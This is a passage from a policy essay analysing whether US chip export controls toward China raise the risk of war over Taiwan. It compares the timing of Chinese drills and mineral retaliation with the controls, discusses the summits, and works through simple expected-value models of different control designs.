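| May 2024 | | Joint Sword-2024A: Lai's inaugural speech |
| October 2024 | | Joint Sword-2024B: Lai's National Day speech |
| December 2024 | Tightened: more equipment and memory | Unannounced surge: no reason given |
| April 2025 | Tightened: Nvidia's H20 banned | Strait Thunder-2025A, before the H20 ban: Lai calls the mainland a "hostile external force" |
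| July 2025 | Eased: H20 allowed again | |
| September 2025 | Tightened: Entity List extended to affiliates | |
| November 2025 | Eased: affiliates rule suspended | |
| December 2025 | Eased: Trump agrees to H200 sales | Justice Mission-2025: American arms package for Taiwan |
| May 2026 | Tightened: Chinese companies' overseas units | |
| November 2026 | Tightened: remote access to chips | Unannounced drills, before the new rule: no reason given |

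All seven reasons Beijing gave for its exercises concern Taiwan's leaders, a visit by an American politician or American weapons, and none concerns chips. The exercises usually began soon after the events Beijing blamed. Joint Sword-2024A, for example, began three days after Lai's inauguration, and Justice Mission began about two weeks after Washington announced the arms package. But the next large exercise after the October 2022 controls came six months later, and the next one after the October 2023 controls came seven months later.

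China's military surge around Taiwan in December 2024 is the best candidate for a military response to the controls, because it came about a week after new American export rules. But Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had also just returned from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and similar trips had led to Chinese drills before. China never confirmed that it was holding exercises, according to a Reuters timeline reprinted in Malay Mail (2025).

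Easing the controls did not reduce tensions either. Three weeks after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 chip, China began Justice Mission, its most extensive war games around Taiwan up to then. In *Creeping Closer*, Reed, Connell and Walberg report that Chinese state media described the exercise as partly a response to the $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan.

China's everyday military pressure on Taiwan has also followed Taiwan's politics more closely than the chip rules. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone 3,764 times in 2025, 22.4 percent more than in 2024, itself a record year. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* traces the higher level of activity back to Lai's inauguration in May 2024.

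In early November 2026, China gathered more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region for drills that included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard 2026) reports that the naval deployment was larger than the one for Justice Mission. Officials in Taipei thought China wanted to put pressure on Taiwan and other governments before that month's international meetings. *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang 2026) says the deployment was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. The deployment came before Washington issued its remote-access rule on 16 November.

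### What the dates can't settle

There are too few Chinese military exercises to rule out a link with American export controls. The four main tightenings of the controls between October 2022 and the end of 2025 came in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. None of the six exercises announced in that period began in the two months after a tightening. But those four two-month windows cover only about a fifth of the period, so six exercises scattered at random would all miss them 26 percent of the time (0.8<sup>6</sup>).

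The timing of China's drills fits the reasons Beijing gives for them, which makes those reasons more believable, but they could still be incomplete. Beijing presents Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and tying a drill to a dispute over processors would weaken that case.

More seriously, exercises may be the wrong thing to count. According to the autarky argument, China would have less to lose in a war as its fabs replace imports, which takes years. The fear of falling behind in AI would also build slowly. Either could make Chinese leaders more willing to fight without leading them to hold more exercises, and a government planning a surprise attack might hold fewer. The record is therefore evidence against the idea that China answers chip controls with military threats, but it is much weaker evidence about the slower mechanisms.

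Finally, both governments adjust their behaviour to the state of the relationship. Taiwan Security Monitor (2026), a research project at George Mason University, recorded a surge of Chinese flights on 15–18 September 2026, which overlapped with Taiwanese missile-firing exercises, and then a lull around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. In November the project again found little activity around a summit, although the month also included a record day and four joint combat readiness patrols (Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). If both sides hold back before a summit, new controls and new drills will tend to fall in the same tense months even if neither causes the other.

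### Retaliation with minerals

China has responded to export controls much more directly through trade. It took its main trade measures within days of an action by the United States or an ally.

| Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2023: export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its equipment rules three days earlier |
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls the day before |
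| 4 April 2025: export licences for seven rare earths | Large new American tariffs two days earlier |
| 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | The American affiliates rule ten days earlier |
| 17 November 2026: threat of unspecified countermeasures | The remote-access rule the day before |

Gallium and germanium are used in radars, night-vision equipment and some types of chip, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. China mined 61 percent and refined 91 percent of the key rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by S&P Global (2026). These materials are chokepoints like ASML's EUV machines, though other countries could open mines and refineries faster than anyone could copy the machines.

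The controls of October 2025 went furthest. They added five more rare earths and required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. China copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control a chip made in Taiwan. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in reply.

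Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce, under which China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China also promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. But the licensing requirements China introduced in April 2025 still tightly restricted some exports in May 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

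Each side kept testing the other during the truce. Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, told the Trivium China Podcast shortly before the September 2026 summit that the relationship was an "unstable equilibrium". China had issued three State Council decrees within about 90 days that extended its powers to retaliate. It had also put the American rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its control lists. Cory Combs of Trivium, a consultancy, judged that China's responses over the summer were proportionate and did not escalate the dispute.

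When Washington issued the remote-access rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The rule took effect two days later.

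On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade academy called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Throughout the truce, one clause of the 2024 notice continued to ban the sale of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users.

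### A step towards war or a substitute for it

China's mineral controls have so far worked mostly as a substitute for force. They gave Beijing a way to retaliate against US restrictions, and in October 2025 they helped to get one suspended. In 1941, Japan could not cut off anything that the United States badly needed, so its leaders thought they had to either give in or fight. If China can bargain for the return of some of what it has lost, then q in the earlier inequality, the chance of getting supplies in peace, is higher.

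Retaliation can also prevent the kind of misjudgement of resolve that Fearon describes. Withholding rare earths shows more resolve than a protest would, because Chinese mines and refiners lose sales. It gives American officials some evidence of how much harm China will accept, which they would otherwise have to guess in a crisis over Taiwan.

But the same measures could make a war more likely in the longer run. They give the United States a reason to build its own mines and refineries, and it would lose less by fighting China if it no longer needed Chinese minerals. This is the autarky argument applied to the United States instead of China. The ban on sales to American military users could also slow production of the missiles and aircraft that the United States would need to defend Taiwan, which would raise China's chance of winning. A government preparing for war would keep that ban in force,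 but one that only resented American arms sales might keep it too.

The spiral that Copeland fears was visible in the autumn of 2025, when each government went from a new rule to a much larger threat within two weeks. Medeiros thinks neither side knows which action would go too far, and he expects a "snapback" to open rivalry like that of 2020. Still, the 2025 dispute ended in negotiation. Medeiros also notes that China's coast guard became more active east of Taiwan after the Busan truce, which suggests that Beijing treats its pressure on the island and its trade dispute with Washington as largely separate.

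### Taiwan and chips at the summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, Xi gave his warning about conflict and called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". The American account of the meeting didn't mention Taiwan. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the American account covered trade, investment and regional security. The White House also announced that China would address shortages of some rare earths, but the Chinese commerce ministry's summary didn't mention them.

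The September summit in Washington did not resolve the disputes over Taiwan or chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), the Taiwan specialist David Sacks (not Trump's former AI adviser) reports that Xi asked the United States to keep opposing Taiwanese independence and to handle the question "with caution". Sacks thinks the Chinese wording implies that Trump had already changed American policy and only had to stick to it. Trump did not say he opposed independence, American officials said the policy was unchanged, and neither government mentioned Taiwan in its closing summary.

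Beijing wanted looser controls on the most advanced chips but did not get them. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also extended the Busan truce to 10 January 2027 and named $30 billion of goods from each country that could face lower tariffs.

The third meeting, in Shenzhen, took place on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

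Xi did not connect the chip controls with Taiwan in any of the published accounts. He presented Taiwan as the foundation of the whole relationship and chips as one of several trade disputes. If he had thought the controls were pushing him towards war, he would have had a strong reason to tell Trump, since the warning might have got them lifted. He may have done so in private, but his officials would probably have let it be known, as they did with his warning in May.

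Arms sales are the more obvious subject for bargaining over Taiwan. Sacks reports that Beijing wants to delay a pending $14 billion American sale to Taiwan indefinitely, and Trump has said he discussed arms sales with Xi. But not every delay is a concession to China. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, blames limited production for the wait for some missiles, which the United States is also using in its war with Iran (ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026)).

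### Old motives and present costs

The record of exercises and summits fits the objection that Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons that have little to do with chips. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China saw the island as part of its "great rejuvenation" long before advanced AI, and that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule. In her view, this interest does not depend on any economic benefit Taiwan might bring.

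McKinney's answer to critics of "Broken Nest" also applies here. A long-standing motive cannot by itself explain why China would attack in one year rather than another, and he counts Taiwan's chip industry among the things that have changed over the past 25 years.

The earlier numbers illustrate when he would be right. China's leaders value winning at 100 for political reasons alone, and the harm to them from fighting and lost trade is 80. Suppose a chance of capturing the fabs raises the value of winning to 120.

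| China's chance of winning | Value of war without the fabs | Value of war with the fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −30 | −20 |
| 70 percent | −10 | 4 |

If peace is worth zero to China, the fabs don't change its decision when its chance of winning is 50 percent. At 70 percent, they make war the better choice, even though five sixths of what China hopes to gain is still political. The objection therefore defeats the claim that China would invade Taiwan *for* its chips, but not the claim that chips could affect when it invades.

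McKinney's answer also weakens his own side of the argument. If the motives for war are old and the decision depends on present gains and losses, then all of those count, and China's chance of winning and the likely American response matter more than anything the chip controls have changed. In the table, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent adds 20 to the value of war without the fabs, twice what the fabs add at 50 percent. McKinney himself describes the improvement in deterrence from threatening to disable the fabs as "on the margin".

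A stronger version of the objection is that Xi would not weigh the consequences of war at all if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently. A declaration of independence might make him fight even if China still depended on foreign chips and the war would ruin TSMC. McKinney's answer would still hold in ordinary times.

### Forecasts of a war

The best-known forecast about Taiwan came in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of American forces in the region, told the Senate that the threat to the island was "manifest during this decade, in fact in the next six years". It is often misquoted as a prediction that China would invade by 2027. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade in that or any other year.

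The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 also describes a goal for China's forces rather than a date for war. Beijing aims to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, according to Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of the report. China set its military targets for that year before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused them.

General Mike Minihan of the US Air Force predicted war with China in a memo to his officers that leaked in January 2023. "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025," he wrote. He based this on politics, mainly the Taiwanese and American presidential elections of 2024, and he was wrong. *China in 2026* (2025), an article published that November, called a steady increase in political, economic and military pressure the most likely course for 2026, rather than "a full-fledged conflict".

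In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, most of the 52 American specialists thought China could impose a quarantine or a blockade on Taiwan. Only about a quarter of them, and about a sixth of the 35 Taiwanese specialists, thought it could carry out an invasion. In the Atlantic Council's surveys of a broader group of strategists, the share who thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50 percent in 2024 to 65 percent in 2025.

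That rise came during a period of tighter chip controls, but also after two large exercises and Trump's re-election, and respondents were not asked for reasons. The CSIS questions about what China could do did not cover what would make it act. McKinney and Harris count the cutting off of chip supplies among the causes in their estimate, but give no separate figure for it. Asking each specialist to estimate the probability of war with and without the controls would test the arguments about them more directly.

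## How timing and the kind of control change the risk

The usual autarky argument and the argument that China might seize Taiwan's fabs can't both hold for the same chip at the same time. The autarky argument assumes that Chinese firms succeed in replacing foreign chips, since only then would China lose less by fighting. The seizure argument assumes that those firms fail, because a country that can make leading-edge chips at home has little use for captured factories.

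McKinney answers that either outcome is dangerous. If China finds substitutes, a war would harm it less, and if it doesn't, Taiwan's chip industry becomes more valuable to it. He may be right about both, but his argument is hard to test because he predicts danger in either case. He also leaves out the controls' effect on China's armed forces, so he doesn't show that the controls make war more likely.

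Both arguments can be true at once if they apply to different products, and this seems closer to China's situation in late 2026 than either argument alone. Chinese foundries have replaced many imported mature chips, which reduces the losses China would suffer in a war. But Chinese companies still can't get enough AI processors, and that shortage might make TSMC a tempting target.

### Before and after China catches up

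The arguments may also apply at different times. In the inequality used earlier, China prefers war if pB − C − L > Q. The table shows how the invented numbers from the starting case change over two periods. In the early period, China has no substitutes, wants the fabs and expects to fall behind. In the later period, it makes its own chips and the military delay is over.

| | p | B | C | L | Q | War falls short by |
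|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Early, small military effect | 0.4 | 120 | 40 | 40 | −10 | 22 |
| Early, large military effect | 0.3 | 120 | 40 | 40 | −10 | 34 |
| Later, after substitution | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The controls make the early period safer only if they cut China's chance of winning below one in three. A cut that large within a few years is hard to believe, since most of the weapons China would use before 2030 contain chips it can already make. But there is little evidence that Beijing wants the fabs or expects to fall behind for good. If it does neither, B stays at 100 and Q at zero, and even a small cut in China's chance of winning (p), from 0.5 to 0.45, makes the early period safer, with a shortfall of 35.

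McKinney would object that L should fall early too, because a war can't take away imports that the controls have already blocked. If L were 35 instead of 40, each early shortfall would be 5 smaller.

Suppose one crisis occurs each period and suddenly lowers the value of peace to Beijing by an amount equally likely to be anything from zero to 40. War follows if that amount exceeds the shortfall.

| | Risk of war, early crisis only | Risk of war, both crises |
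|---|---|---|
| No controls, and China never replaces foreign chips | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| No controls, and China replaces them anyway | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| Controls with a small military effect | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| Controls with a large military effect | 15.0% | 57.5% |

Controls with a large military effect reduce the risk if all the danger is in the near future. If the danger lasts, they reduce the total risk only if China would have replaced foreign chips anyway. Pham and Scholten say their case against broad controls assumes that the risk of conflict is spread over the short and long term. They accept that an analyst who expects high danger now and little later might prefer the technological edge.

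Forecasts about AI matter for the same reason. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

### What each kind of control changes

The controls differ in how quickly they work and which part of China's decision they affect. The table gives the likely effect of tightening each kind, based on evidence about Chinese production, the PLA and Taiwan's fabs.

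| Control on | What China would lose in a war | Appeal of Taiwan's fabs | Fear of falling behind in AI | China's military progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Falls at once, and again as Huawei gains customers | Rises | Rises quickly | Slows soon, mainly through commercial AI models |
| Chipmaking equipment | Stays high where China has no machine of its own, and falls where it has | Rises if China can't buy the chips either | Builds slowly | Slows years later |
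| Subsystems and parts | Stays high for longer | Depends on whether Chinese firms learn to make the parts | Builds slowly | Slows years later |
| Remote computing | Falls at once | Changes little | Rises quickly | Slows soon, mainly in training AI models |
| Foundry access | Falls at once | Rises most | Rises | Slows as Chinese-designed chips get worse |

Foundry access has the most direct connection to Taiwan. A Chinese chip designer cut off from TSMC has less to lose if a war stops the fabs, and more reason to want them under Chinese control.

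Rented computing restrains China more than purchased chips do, because the buyer of a chip keeps it. Just Security compares AI chips to generators rather than to utility companies. A Chinese company that bought 100 processors could keep using most of them for years after a war cut off the supply. If it rented them in Malaysia, it could lose all 100 on the first day of the war. The November 2026 rule therefore restricted the kind of access that Washington could most easily have withdrawn in a crisis.

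Washington had trouble policing the rental business, however. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. If rented chips end up in China, Washington can no longer withdraw access to them.

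Controls on subsystems can also put pressure on allies. In October 2022 the chip analyst Doug O'Laughlin told Schneider, in *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, that Washington could almost certainly pressure ASML because a San Diego company makes an important part of its machines. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in the same discussion that firms with a large Chinese business might remove American parts to escape American jurisdiction. The autarky argument would then apply to allies too, since each use of this pressure gives them a reason to stop depending on American parts.

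### Selling chips but not machines

One way to keep China dependent without cutting off its computing power is to sell it chips but not the machines that make them. Copeland wanted something like this in 2022, and so did Pottinger in 2023, though he has since opposed sales of the H200. The technology analyst Ben Thompson goes further in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025). He would let Huawei order chips from TSMC again and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best processors, while closing the gaps in the equipment controls.

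Thompson expects Huawei would choose TSMC's better chips, whatever its founder says about not needing foreign suppliers. SMIC would then get fewer orders, and China would have more to lose by attacking Taiwan. He also thinks the plan would remove China's fear that American military AI will pull ahead, which is a reason to attack soon.

Thompson repeated the proposal in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion.

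Thompson admits that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", and that stricter equipment controls might lead China to build its own machines. With the earlier numbers, full access to chips would restore B to 100, L to 40 and Q to zero. If p stayed at 0.5, war would again fall short by 30. If the extra computing power raised p to 0.6, war would fall short by only 20, which is worse than the 22 under controls with a small military effect. The plan therefore reduces the risk only if better chips help China's armed forces little enough to keep the shortfall above 22.

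It would also need Beijing's cooperation. Beijing has restricted imports of H200s, but its draft rules of October 2026 left Chinese designers largely free to use foreign foundries. Nvidia's chips take customers from Huawei, whereas Huawei could use TSMC's fabs to make its own chips better. Beijing may therefore be willing to depend on foreign foundries, though Washington has since blocked most of that access for advanced chips.

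### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia and parts of the Trump administration have argued that selling chips to China holds it back from self-sufficiency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*), though he meant only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wanted to take market share from Huawei without selling China the latest chips (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told an audience that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He said that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune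 2025).

The supposed addiction is mostly to software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a set of tools called CUDA, while Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) says that switching platforms can cause costly delays, so developers who have switched may not want to switch back. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supported the sales as a chance to keep China "on the hook" while its companies still wanted the H200, but objected to the US government's demand for a share of the revenue.

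Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains how this reasoning leads to a sliding limit on chip sales. With a fixed limit, Huawei gets the Chinese market to itself as soon as its chips pass the limit. A sliding limit rises as Huawei's chips improve, so Nvidia can always offer a competitive chip.

Opponents say the sales help China's AI and its armed forces without slowing its search for substitutes. FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) made this objection to selling the H20, a much weaker chip than the H200. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said even the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could then produce. CNAS (2025) accepts that developers get used to Nvidia's tools but calls it an "illusion" that sales could trap China in the American system.

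Sales in 2026 mostly support the opponents' point about dependence. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. But around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, so Chinese customers could not come to depend on them.

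Even a successful commercial lock-in would be a weak restraint on war. Chinese companies would keep their installed chips and software but lose access to new chips, updates and repairs. That loss would hurt more each year but not much in the first months, so Chinese leaders could largely ignore it if they expected a short war.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a compromise that August. Under it, American firms could sell China only chips marginally better than the best it could make in commercial quantities, and China's total AI computing power could not exceed 10 percent of America's. If Huawei's best chip scored 100 on some measure, Nvidia might sell one that scored 110, and the limit would rise as Huawei improved. By Epoch AI's estimates, China was still below the 10 percent cap at the end of 2025. But the cap would make China's inferiority an official American aim,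 which could strengthen the fear of falling behind that is supposed to make an attack attractive.

### Narrow controls with a way out

Pham and Scholten want to limit export controls to technologies with direct military applications, and to design them with the companies that make those technologies. The controls would expire unless the government renewed them, and would state the conditions for lifting them. Pham and Scholten think this would signal restraint instead of permanent containment and give China less reason to replace its suppliers.

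In the discussion with Schneider, Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group described a policy debate about whether to maintain a "strategic one-way dependency", in which China keeps needing American inputs, especially for mature technology. She argued that very broad controls would undermine this, because American firms can't make China more dependent on them if they can't sell to it. She also thought that the disputes over technology and Taiwan could worsen each other, and that pushing China towards an existential crisis "could have some big effects".

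A test of direct military use is hard to apply to chips because the same processors can train both a shopping assistant and a model that the PLA later adapts. Chorzempa said in 2022 that American regulators had come to believe they could not separate commercial from military uses and so had to control everything.

Pham and Scholten don't say which existing controls they would lift. Their test, if applied literally, might even allow sales of EUV machines, which no army uses directly. China would then depend less on Taiwan and more on ASML, and it isn't clear from their theory which dependence would restrain China more.

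Washington could instead judge each control by how soon China could replace the product. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* recommended in 2023 restricting only what China can't copy soon, and relaxing each control as China gets close. This would keep the lithography controls but drop many on ordinary tools, where Chinese makers have gained most from the loss of foreign competition.

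Clear conditions for lifting the controls could give Beijing a reason to keep the peace, because it would know what it would gain by doing so. Pham and Scholten think such conditions might also help deter a blockade or political pressure, if Washington made clear which Chinese decisions it would punish and which reversals it would reward. CSIS says American governments used to adjust controls when an adversary's behaviour changed, new technology reduced the risk or new threats appeared.

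But offering to ease controls if China meets certain conditions conflicts with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead. Sullivan told The Wire China in *Walling Off China* (2025) that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". China could also meet a condition for a year, buy all the chips it could, and then resume pressuring Taiwan with better-equipped forces.

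### The cost of changing course

Pham and Scholten argue that controls gain time only if Washington enforces them consistently, and that it hasn't. Events in November 2026 support their argument. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been pressing his staff for months to approve H200 sales faster. On 16 November, BIS announced the remote-access rule. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

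Tang reports that President Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Congress may make policy less flexible. The House has passed a bill to control remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips.

A temporary control can have permanent effects. Suppose a Chinese company would have to spend 30 to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips and would lose 100 if Nvidia's supply stopped before it had done so. If it sees a 20 percent chance of a cut-off, its expected loss is 20, so it stays with Nvidia. If a sudden ban raises that chance to 40 percent, its expected loss is 40, so it switches. Lifting the ban won't then bring it back, because returning to Nvidia would also cost money. Software lock-in, which was supposed to keep China on American chips, would instead make the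 company less likely to return to them.

Alternating between banning and allowing chip sales can increase the risk of war in two ways. Each ban gives Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes, and each period of sales adds to the computing power that could help the PLA. Consistently banning or consistently allowing sales would avoid one of these effects.

### Friendshoring or reshoring

Pham and Scholten also want the United States to favor moving production to allied countries (friendshoring) over bringing it home (reshoring). They count the Arizona fabs as "smart friendshoring" because the fabs still need allied suppliers. They see full reshoring as a collective-action problem, in which each country makes itself safer by becoming self-sufficient but together they remove what restrains them all. They also fear that American tariff threats could split the alliance that controls the chokepoints,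 and note that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was courting European leaders in March 2026.

Friendshoring still reduces America's stake in Taiwan, because a new TSMC fab in Japan or Germany lowers what Americans would lose with the island about as much as one in Arizona does. If Washington would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, a fab in any of these places weakens its motive. But friendshoring keeps many allies involved in making each chip, so more countries would have a reason to join sanctions, and China would still need inputs from all of them.

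Leaving production in Taiwan is also dangerous, because China could stop American AI with one attack. Thompson therefore wants the United States to subsidise domestic fabs for older chips and to give Intel enough orders to compete with TSMC. He thinks the United States has to accept China's renewed dependence on Taiwan until those fabs exist.

Reducing the world's dependence on Taiwan for the best chips will take years under any policy. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, but a fab takes two to three years to build, and its chief executive expected a significant increase in capacity only in 2028 and 2029. Stratechery argues that Nvidia and other customers are unlikely to pay for a second supplier as insurance against a war that may never happen. They may pay for one because TSMC can't make enough chips for them. If so, demand for AI will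 affect how long the dependence on Taiwan lasts more than any theory of deterrence will.
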